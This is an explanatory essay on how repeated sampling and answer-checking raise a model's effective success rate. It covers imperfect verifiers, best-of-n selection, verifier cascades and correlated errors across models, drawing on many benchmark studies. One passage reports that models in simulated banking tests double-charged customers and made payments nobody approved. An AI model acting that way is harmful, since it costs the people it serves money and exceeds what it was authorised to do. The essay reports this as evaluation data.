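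The cost of checking can determine which model is cheaper to use. A weak model might be right 5% of the time at one cent per attempt, and a strong one 60% of the time at 50 cents. If checking is free, a correct answer costs an average of 20 cents from the weak model and 83 cents from the strong one. If each check takes ten cents of someone's time, a correct answer costs $2.20 from the weak model and $1 from the strong one.

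Brown and colleagues compared models on SWE-bench Lite, using software tests to check the solutions. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Those are 2024 prices for now-obsolete models, but the comparison shows that a weaker model given several attempts could be both cheaper and more successful than a stronger model given one.

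Independent attempts can also be better value than a longer process with the same model. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) finds that, at equal cost, the chance of success rises more slowly with an agent that works through a series of queries than with independent attempts.

Impossible tasks make filtering require more attempts, because the user doesn't know when to stop. With the model that has a 10% chance per attempt on half the tasks and none on the rest, a user who gives up on a task after 22 failures makes about 34 attempts for every task she solves. If she knew which tasks were impossible and skipped them, she would make only ten.

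A user with many tasks can reduce this waste by moving on after each failure. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, call this method Reset and Discard. The user tries every task once, drops the ones that the model has solved, and goes round again with the rest. They compared it with staying on each task until the model solves it, using the recorded DeepSeek attempts at 266 of the SWE-bench Lite problems:

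| Share of problems solved | Attempts when staying on each problem | Attempts when moving on after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 |
| 10% | 6,448 | 182 |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 |

Moving on works because a failure is evidence that the task is hard, so the next attempt is better used on a task the model hasn't yet failed. Meir and colleagues prove that one attempt per round is the best possible schedule when attempts are independent and nobody knows the difficulties in advance. The last few tasks still take many attempts, since at the paper's measured rate on these problems, halving the number still unsolved takes roughly 300 times as many attempts per problem.

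The average score is much less ambiguous for a user who would accept a solution to any of the tasks. If the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, a user who needs a particular task done will probably get nothing, however often they ask, but a user who will accept any of them needs at most about twenty attempts on average, each at a different task. Anyone making an inability argument therefore has to specify whether the threat scenario requires one particular result or could succeed with any of many.

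### Checking each step of a longer task

Filtering can help even more with a task that has several steps. Suppose there are five, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time if the earlier ones are correct. A complete run succeeds with probability 0.2^5 = 0.00032, or once in 3,125 runs. A developer who tested the model on a few hundred complete runs would probably record a score of zero.

If the user can check each step before going on to the next, each step takes five attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 25 single-step attempts. That is about as much work for the model as five complete runs. With 44 single-step attempts, the user has a 95% chance of finishing. A user who can check only the final result would need about 9,400 complete runs for the same chance.

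This works only if the user can check each step by itself. If they can check only after the third step and at the end, they need an average of 125 attempts at the first three steps together and 25 at the last two together. Passing each check must also mean that the finished whole will work, since five parts of a machine can each meet their specifications and still not fit together.

The steps of a real task are rarely equally hard. If a task has five steps with chances of success p₁ to p₅, the average number of attempts is 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄ + 1/p₅, so one very hard step can account for nearly all the attempts. Four steps with a 90% chance and one with a 1% chance take about 104 attempts on average, of which the hard step takes 100. If the model can never do one of the steps, checking the others doesn't help, and the user has to do that step some other way.

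*DrSai* (2026) describes a system that analyzes data from BESIII, a particle physics experiment, by splitting each analysis into sub-tasks and letting a language model retry each one. Most models succeeded more often as the limit on attempts rose from one to five and then nine, though success rates were lower on a step that required precise code.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gives some evidence that models often fail at steps they are able to do. It tested 12 models on 73 simulated aircraft emergencies, with three runs of each. When a model omitted a required step in a failed run, it carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A pilot who noticed the omission could ask for the missing step, if there was time.

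### When a failed attempt does damage

Benchmarks usually measure coverage as if failed attempts were harmless. Suvarna and colleagues started every attempt in a fresh copy of the computer environment, and Rupawalla started every run from the same set of bank records. Outside a test, any changes made by the first attempt are still there when the second begins.

In the banking tests, many failed attempts moved simulated money. On one task, the four models charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. In 41 attempts on other tasks, they made payments that nobody had approved or that differed from the approved amount. A user who rejected those attempts afterwards would still have had to recover the money.

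Some of the errors would also have been easy to miss. On a task that involved dividing $40,000 among three partners, the shares added up to $40,000 in all 32 attempts but were wrong in 15. Someone who checked only the total would have accepted them all. One partner received $165 too much, which a bank could correct later, but an undetected mistake in the design of a bridge might not be discovered until the bridge fell.

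Scarce materials limit the number of attempts. Suppose a museum conservator has enough flakes of old paint to test three cleaning solvents, and each solvent the model suggests has a 5% chance of being suitable. Three tests give her only a 14% chance of finding a good one. If she can discard 90% of the unsuitable suggestions by reading them, before using any paint, and keep all the suitable ones, each solvent she tests has a 34% chance of working, and three tests give her a 72% chance of finding one that does.

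Slow trials have a similar effect. A plant breeder who can try one suggestion per growing season, each with a 5% chance of working, will need 20 seasons on average to find one that works, unless she has the land and seed to try many at once.

Some attempts can't be repeated. In 30.6% of the model-emergency pairs in *AeroCopilotBench*, the model succeeded in some of its three runs and failed in others. A crew in a real emergency may get only one run, so per-attempt accuracy is the right measure for them. An airline that used the model to draft a checklist could test the drafts in a simulator first and give the crew only the one that worked. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to satisfy if the user can filter the model's attempts before the step that can't be undone.

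Many cases lie between harmless failure and a single chance. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the project, perhaps by destroying equipment or using up the last of the money. The probability of eventually succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.05, this probability is about 84% if one failure in a hundred is fatal to the project, 51% if one in twenty is, and 10% if half are.

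The value of d depends on the person as well as the task. Someone who intends harm may not care about damage to others that would stop a bank or an airline from trying again. But a failed attempt may also injure them or alert the police, and a test in which every attempt starts afresh includes neither risk.

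## How imperfect checking limits the gain from more attempts

A user who keeps sampling until an answer passes their check will sometimes stop at a wrong one. Coverage doesn't account for these false positives, so it can greatly overstate the user's chance of ending up with a correct answer.

### The share of accepted answers that are correct

Let p be the model's per-attempt accuracy, as before. Let s be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A fraction ps of all attempts are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. Therefore

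share of accepted answers that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the model is right 5% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers. Ten thousand attempts then produce 500 correct answers, of which the verifier accepts 450, and 9,500 wrong ones. If the verifier also accepts 1% of the wrong answers, that adds 95, and about 83% of accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 5% of the wrong answers, that adds 475, and the correct share falls to 49%. If it accepts 20%, that adds 1,900, and the share falls to 19%.

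The model produces 19 wrong answers for every correct one, so if the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 20, only about half of the accepted answers are correct. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 400.

More attempts don't change these percentages. Each attempt is a fresh draw, so the first accepted answer is as likely to be correct after 300 rejections as after three. Iyengar derives the exact result. If A = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt, then

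chance of ending with a correct answer after n attempts = (ps / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^n)

As n grows, the verifier becomes almost certain to accept at least one answer, but the share of accepted answers that are correct, ps / A, does not change. The table shows this for p = 0.05 and s = 0.9, assuming the user takes the first accepted answer.

| Attempts | Coverage | Ends with a correct answer, f = 0.01 | Same, f = 0.05 | Same, f = 0.2 |
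|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 30% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 78% | 48% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 82% | 49% | 19% |

False positives reduce the chance of success only slightly in the first few attempts. Iyengar proves that the reduction over n attempts is at most nf. With f = 0.01 and ten attempts, the limit is ten percentage points, and the actual reduction in this example is under two.

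Filtering helps despite the ceiling. Even with f = 0.05, it raises the user's chance of a correct answer from 5% to 49%. If f is zero, as it nearly is for a proof checker, there is no ceiling, and the chance of success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

A user with attempts to spare can also increase the share of accepted answers that are correct by checking more strictly. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by s/f, where s and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the check accepts. The model's answers start at odds of 1 to 19, and a verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 multiplies these odds by 18. A stricter verifier that accepts only 30% of correct answers and 0.3% of wrong ones would multiply them by 100, making 84% of accepted answers correct. The user would then need about 56 attempts for each accepted answer instead of 11.

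Iyengar found this trade-off in data on 492 real software issues, where an AI model had estimated the probability that each proposed fix was correct. With one attempt per issue, rejecting fixes rated below 50% lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter removed correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more. Its results were within about a third of a percentage point of those from the best possible choices.

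### Sampling code until it passes the tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the best-known experiments on this limit. They examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed its tests.

Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss many errors. Other researchers had published extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests for each exercise. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether a program was correct, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval+ exercise and 50 for each MBPP+ exercise.

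One false positive was a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list. It also rounded every number down to a whole number, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was, the more of its passing programs were wrong, as a share of the total. Below a certain level, a model's passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so the model could not match one GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited sampling. The pattern was stronger on exercises with poor tests, which made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ exercises in the analysis and 128 of the 321 from MBPP+.

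Stroebl and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong programs that pass. Iyengar measured f on HumanEval and found the opposite trend, with f rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

Both findings can be true because a strong model produces so few wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of f, a wrong program from the strong model is about twenty times as likely to pass the tests as one from the weak model. Even so, 95% of the strong model's passing programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

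So f has to be measured on the particular model's own wrong answers. Iyengar found the same problem with reward models, which are trained to score answers. When the passing score stayed fixed, 16 of 19 reward models let through more wrong mathematics answers from a stronger generator. The difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the passing score for each generator, but a fixed set of tests has no such setting to adjust.

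### Why false positives build up on hard tasks

In the same experiments, the share of false positives also rose with the number of attempts. The formula gives a constant share for a single task, but a set of tasks usually contains easy and hard ones. The model soon solves the easy tasks, which leaves the hard ones, where correct answers are rare and an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong.

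Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model of how Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, performs on the HumanEval programming exercises. It treats 58% of the exercises as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. It assumes the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. If the first program fails and the second passes, the second is correct 58% of the time. If the third is the first to pass, it is correct 42% of the time.

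Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, report a similar rise for mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts were needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution, then had human experts check samples of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two AI judges also rechecked the solutions, and in the five-to-eight group they found only 13% and 24% wrong. A user who relied on such a judge would have badly underestimated the error rate.

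To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues scored each outcome. A correct program earned one point, and a false positive lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on the scenario. If nothing passed, the score was zero. They deducted nothing for the attempts themselves. They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, with 200 programs per exercise, and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings.

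When the penalty for a false positive was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. At lower penalties, the best limit varied a lot between models, because false positives built up quickly for some and slowly for others. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

If a correct program gains one point and a wrong one loses four, an accepted program is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. On a single task of known difficulty, that chance is the same at every attempt, so the user should either continue until a program passes or never start. A limit of a few attempts makes sense only when the user doesn't know how hard the task is, because each rejection is evidence that it is hard. In the simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, an accepted program has an 84%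 chance of being correct on the first attempt but only 58% on the second, after one rejection, so the user should stop after one attempt.

### What the coding experiments leave out

The user in these experiments accepts the first program that passes the tests, without reading it or writing more tests after seeing what it does. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study refining a solution after it passes, or ways to make the attempts more varied. They studied only code, with tests written by people. They suspect that tests written by a model could make matters worse by also rejecting correct programs.

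They also don't estimate how much harm false positives do in any real use, and the best number of attempts depends heavily on this. A programmer who sees a bad program crash within a minute loses very little and can go back to sampling, so the crash is in effect another check.

The comparison with GPT-4o does not measure uplift. A model whose accepted answers are correct 60% of the time is less reliable than a stronger model that is right 90% of the time, but it may be very valuable to someone who would otherwise succeed 5% of the time.

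The models in the study are old, and today's leading models solve such exercises easily. But the ceiling on the gain from more attempts still applies to new models wherever wrong answers can pass the check.

### Ranking answers instead of accepting them

Many users look at several answers and keep the one they like best. This is called best-of-n selection, and its mathematics differs from that of accepting or rejecting answers one at a time.

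Suppose that true quality and the verifier's score both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the model's answers, with correlation ρ between them. Measure each in standard deviations from its average. Quality then equals ρ times the score plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the answer with the highest score raises its expected score to the expected maximum of n draws, and the remainder still averages zero. Hence

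expected gain in quality = ρ × expected maximum of n draws

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives this proof, and its simulations agree with the formula to about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

For n = 100, the expected maximum is about 2.51, so choosing by a perfectly accurate score (ρ = 1) would give an answer about 2.51 standard deviations above average, better than about 99% of the model's answers. With ρ = 0.5, the gain is about 1.25 standard deviations, better than about 89% of them. A perfectly accurate score would give about the same gain with only six answers to choose from.

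Going from 100 answers to 1,000 with ρ = 0.5 adds only 0.37 standard deviations. Improving ρ from 0.5 to 0.65 adds the same amount without any extra answers. The expected maximum has no fixed ceiling, but it rises very slowly as answers are added. The chosen answer can also beat 89% of the others and may well still be wrong if the model is right only 5% of the time.

Real scores don't follow the formula closely. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested AI judges that read programs without running them. The judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave 74% of the gain that perfect ranking would have given. The judges were good at ranking the best programs at the top, even though their numerical scores were inaccurate. In another experiment, a score with a correlation of about 0.5 gave only 32% of the possible gain when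 choosing from 4,096 programs. A version of the formula based on rank order predicted the AI judges' results with a typical error of about 4%.

Users can also score an answer by how often it recurs, as in majority voting. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) finds that this method's accuracy levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, even though coverage keeps rising.

### When a high score stops meaning a good answer

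An answer can get a high score because it is good or because of an error in the scoring. The more answers a user generates, the more likely it is that the highest score results from such an error. Beyond some point, choosing from more answers can lead the user to pick a worse one, an effect researchers call over-optimisation.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* demonstrated this limit with tiny programs made of four arithmetic steps. A program's true quality was the share of eight test cases it got right. The flawed score used to choose among programs was based only on which steps appeared and in what order, using patterns learned from 1,000 labelled examples for each task. As the number of candidates grew, the top-scoring program's score kept rising, but its true quality rose only until there were about 512 candidates. At 2,048 it had fallen to 0.10, close to the 0.08 average for a random program.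 Choosing by running the programs gave a quality of 0.83.

The decline did not appear in a larger version of the experiment, with about ten billion possible programs. Results with the flawed score levelled off instead, and results with a better learned score were still improving at 4,096 candidates. Among the AI judges, the weaker one captured 84% of the possible gain when choosing between two programs and 73% when choosing from 32, while the stronger one showed no clear drop. The risk of over-optimisation therefore depends on the verifier and the number of candidates, and a user choosing among ten answers faces much less of it than a system searching through thousands.

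A judge can give a bad program a high score even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The model wrote 32 programs for each programming problem in the ordinary way. In 13% of the problems that could show this effect, the weaker judge gave a score of at least 0.8 to a program whose true quality was 0.2 or less.

One remedy is to reject attempts that score below a set minimum, instead of always taking the one with the top score. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes theoretical work in which best-of-n selection may stop improving as the number of attempts, n, grows, and a method of this kind reduces the problem.

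Another way to ease this limit is to test the chosen answers properly and learn from the failures. In the tiny-program experiment, the programs picked using a fixed score got slightly worse over ten rounds, with quality falling from 0.15 to 0.13. When *Proof-Carrying Cognition* ran the top 32 programs in each round and retrained the score on the results, quality doubled to 0.31. Testing 150 programs picked using the score helped more than testing 1,500 random ones. That advantage did not carry over to real code, where the score was so poor at first that testing its top picks revealed little. Still, the tiny-program result suggests how a person who tries out answers might gradually get better at choosing them.

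### Adding a second check

The most direct way to raise the ceiling is to check the accepted answers again with a different method. Suppose a model that is right 5% of the time produces 10,000 answers, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones (s = 0.9) and 5% of the wrong ones (f = 0.05). It accepts 450 correct answers and 475 wrong ones. A second, independent verifier with the same error rates then accepts 405 of those correct answers and about 24 of the wrong ones, which raises the share of correct answers from 49% to about 94%.

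With the second check, the user needs only slightly more attempts, because the two checks together reject 19% of correct answers, compared with 10% for one check. The second check runs only on the 925 answers that passed the first, so it can be far slower or more expensive.

The calculation assumes that a wrong answer which passes the first check is no more likely than any other wrong answer to pass the second. This assumption fails completely if the programmer runs the same fifty dates twice, and partly if she reads the functions that pass but overlooks the same unusual dates she left out of her tests. If the second check accepts 20% of the wrong answers that passed the first, instead of 5%, the share of correct answers reaches 81%. If it accepts half of them, the share is 63%.

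Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes the effect of a long series of checks. In one example, half the answers are initially correct, and each check accepts every correct answer and on average 30% of wrong ones. Some wrong answers are much more likely to pass than others, so the results of any two checks have a correlation of 0.3 across wrong answers.

| Checks passed | Share correct if checks are independent | Share correct if checks are correlated |
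|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Each check removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so the wrong answers that remain after several rounds are the ones most likely to pass the next check. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would therefore underestimate the failure rate, by a factor of about 3,000 after ten checks.

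If some errors pass every available check, adding more checks can raise reliability only up to a limit. Suppose 1% of the wrong answers from the model that is right 5% of the time are of this kind. Then at most about 84% of the answers that pass will be correct, even with unlimited checks that never reject a correct answer.

Adding checks can make results worse. If some wrong answers pass almost every time while most correct ones are occasionally rejected, a long enough series of checks will reject correct answers faster than wrong ones. Han shows that this can happen even when each check alone accepts correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones.

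### How much AI judges' mistakes overlap

When several AI models check the same answer, their mistakes overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The study counted a label as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, and on two of the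 three datasets it did clearly better.

Such sentences are an unusually difficult test for a panel because people often disagree about them. But Kohli got nearly the same figure, 2.0 votes, when the judges compared pairs of answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten openly available models was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Models still shared errors when they came from different families or training runs, or had different prompts.

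The benefit of repeated judging also depends on the questions. Iyengar studied eight AI judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and found that at least six of them accepted a third of all wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement slightly increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking nine judgements made wrong answers less likely to be accepted, which raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

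According to Iyengar, with many attempts, extra judgements lower the ceiling exactly when they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers.

A second check therefore adds most when it draws on different evidence. Han recommends using a different kind of tool or an outside source rather than adding more judges of the same kind. Averages for a panel can hide the benefit because a new source of evidence may matter only in a small, identifiable set of cases, as *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out. Someone with relevant skills may have several such sources, including a working test, a reference book and their own judgement. An estimate of f for one AI judge is a poor guide to what that person could do with all three.

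### Combining many weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes Weaver, a method for getting better results from imperfect AI verifiers by estimating which ones are reliable. It uses 33 openly available judges and reward models. The best can beat the worst by up to 37.5 percentage points on the same questions, so a simple average gives the bad ones too much influence.

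Weaver first turns every score into a vote to accept or reject, and drops the least useful verifiers. It then has to estimate the error rates of the rest without knowing which answers are correct. Suppose verifiers A and B make their mistakes independently. Then

share of answers that both accept = p × s_A × s_B + (1 − p) × f_A × f_B

share of answers that A accepts = p × s_A + (1 − p) × f_A

Both shares can be counted without an answer key. All 33 verifiers would form 528 pairs, which would give far more equations than there are unknown error rates. Weaver looks for the error rates that best fit these equations, and estimates p from a handful of labelled examples. It then uses the error rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

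Weaver raised Llama 3.3 70B's average success rate from 68.4% for first answers to 87.7% by choosing among 100 answers to each question. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model at the time, averaged 86.7% with one attempt. The weaker model therefore caught up with the stronger one, which Stroebl and colleagues had found impossible for weak models with limited tests. The improvement came from better checking as well as more attempts, since majority voting over the same 100 answers gained less than four points. Running so many verifiers takes a lot of computing, but a small model trained to imitate Weaver's judgements kept about 98% of its accuracy with a tiny fraction of that.

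Weaver did worse on very hard competition problems, where few of the answers were correct. Adding verifiers also helped less and less, because they shared biases on hard questions. These shared biases are a problem for the method because its equations assume that verifiers make mistakes independently.

The result on science questions is less certain than it looks from the average. The original Weaver paper reports 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, up from 42.9% for first answers. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.1% from running Weaver on the same data. Iyengar used the published Weaver scores on the wider GPQA set and got about 43%, worse than relying on a single AI judge. The scores worked well on MATH-500 in all three papers.

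Lee and colleagues' own method, FUSE, needs no labelled answers. It adjusts each verifier's passing mark until the verifiers' votes look as independent as possible, then estimates how accurate each one is. On the Llama 3.3 70B answers, it did about as well as Weaver.

Lee and colleagues also tried both methods on harder questions with newer models. One test used 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, with 50 answers to each from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They had removed every question that the model never answered correctly, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100%. The verifiers they tested did little or no better than choosing an answer at random, which was correct 52.1% of the time. Weaver scored 51.2%, FUSE 54.3%, and the best of the seven individual verifiers 53.5%.

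The other test used 123 problems based on proposals for the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 50 answers to each problem from a smaller open model. This time the nine verifiers were about equally good and made nearly independent mistakes. Averaging their scores raised accuracy from 53.3% to 63.8%, and FUSE did no better.

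## When the wrong answers are all wrong in the same way

The coverage formula treats every attempt as an independent chance of success. It therefore overstates the value of more attempts if a model misreads a question the same way each time, or if several models have learned the same false fact. Researchers call such mistakes correlated errors.

Errors can be correlated between repeated attempts by one model or between different models. In both cases, coverage depends only on how often the attempts fail together, not on whether they give the same wrong answer. But matching wrong answers matter a great deal to anyone who relies on a majority vote, because a correct answer that appears twice would win against ten different wrong answers but lose to one wrong answer that appears ten times.

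### A model that can do only half the tasks

One of the imaginary models compared earlier averages 5% because it has a 10% chance per attempt on half the tasks and none on the rest. Its coverage after k attempts is

coverage = ½ × (1 − 0.9^k)

As k grows, 0.9^k shrinks towards zero, so coverage approaches 50% but never passes it. The table compares this model with one that has a 5% chance on every task.

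| Attempts | Coverage with a 5% chance on every task | Coverage with 10% on half the tasks and none on the rest | In the second case, chance that the next attempt works if all of these failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 92% | 49.7% | 0.05% |

Each failure makes it more likely that the model cannot do the task, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed. The correlation between any two attempts at the same task is only about 0.05, which is the variance of the chances (0.0025) divided by 0.05 × 0.95. A tester could easily overlook a correlation that small, but it halves the coverage the model can ever reach. If the chances were instead spread evenly between 0 and 10%, the correlation would be about 0.02 and coverage would still approach 100%, because almost no task would have a chance of exactly zero.

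Adding a second model helps only if it fails on different tasks. Suppose it too has a 10% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest. Coverage stops at 50% if the two models can do the same half, however many attempts the user makes with both. The limit rises to 75% if their abilities are unrelated, and to 100% if each can do exactly the tasks the other cannot.

A model may also fail a task every time just because of the user's prompt. Repeating that prompt will never work, but adding a missing document or describing the problem differently might.

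### When one model keeps repeating a mistake

Majority voting works if the wrong answers are scattered, but it fails if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various others the remaining 25%. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 attempts is right only about 8% of the time. A set of ten attempts still includes the right answer 97% of the time, so a person who could recognise it would nearly always find it.

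*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions. On most of the questions, a vote over 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer.

Agreement is also a poor sign that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computing course, with 50 answers to each question in each run. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, the model was consistently wrong for every participant who tested it. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content.

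Newer models usually produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but GPT-4.1 does not. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more varied. The experiment compared two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using eight answers to each problem. It measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those are 12 and two are 15, this probability is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5), or about 0.47.

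Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, the probability that wrong answers matched rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond, and from 0.14 to 0.26 on competition mathematics problems that were not multiple choice. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. These effects roughly cancelled, and on the main mathematics set voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

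If a model gives the same wrong answer thirty times, a user who checks answers needs to check it only once. But the user still pays for all thirty attempts and gets only one candidate answer.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show how shared mistakes affect a group of models. They gave 15 models the same 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, written by law students and a legal team and reviewed by experts. Each model answered once, without internet access. Scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring highest.

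The majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, and all 15 models missed five of them. If the models had failed independently at their measured rates, the majority would have been right on about 98%, and the chance of all 15 missing a given question would have been less than one in a billion. Some of the five were poor questions, including one that depended on a document the models did not receive.

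The vote did badly because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would still agree a third of the time.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help a user who had to pick a model without knowing how good each one was. The paper concludes that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best and can use it.

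At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Suppose nine models choose the same wrong option, four choose the right one and two choose another wrong one. A vote picks the most popular option, which is wrong here. A lawyer who looks up the relevant statute has only three options to check, and she can find the right one even if only one model chose it.

Replacing the lawyer with another AI model could bring back the shared mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges without an answer key agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves.

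### How much of the 98.4% is guessing

If 15 people who knew no law guessed independently on a question with four options, the probability that they would all miss it would be 0.75^15, or about 1.3%. At least one of them would therefore be right on about 98.7% of the questions, slightly more than the 98.4% for the 15 models. We can't tell from the 98.4% figure alone how much law the models know.

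By a stricter count, at least four of the 15 models were right on 278 of the 305 questions, or 91%. With 15 random guessers, that would happen on only about 54% of questions, so the models clearly know a good deal of Colombian law. But the best model, Gemini, scored almost as high alone, so much of the extra coverage from the other 14 may be luck. At least one of them was right on 24 of the 29 questions Gemini missed, while 14 random guessers would be expected to cover about 28.

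Multiple-choice questions also make coverage look more useful than it is, because the right answer is always among the options and a lawyer who can recognise it doesn't need any of the models.

Questions without answer choices are a better test of what a lawyer could gain. The same study included 737 of these, and no model averaged above 0.45 on a correctness scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. How directly an answer addressed the question was almost unrelated to how correct it was.

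A skilled user has an advantage in checking the legal citations in these answers. An AI judge rated 53% of 5,140 citations correct. It found that 45% cited a real rule that did not support the claim, and just under 2% cited a rule that does not exist. Experts who checked a sample by hand agreed with 91% of the judge's verdicts on whether an answer contained a bad citation. A lawyer can look up a cited article and reject the citation if the article doesn't support the claim. This check relies on the law itself, so it works even if all 15 models make the same mistake.

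### How widely models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
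|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A user who chooses the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which shows how agreement between models reduces the chance of at least one success. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but about 20% received none. Some of them were probably unsuitable, so not all of the models' agreement was error.

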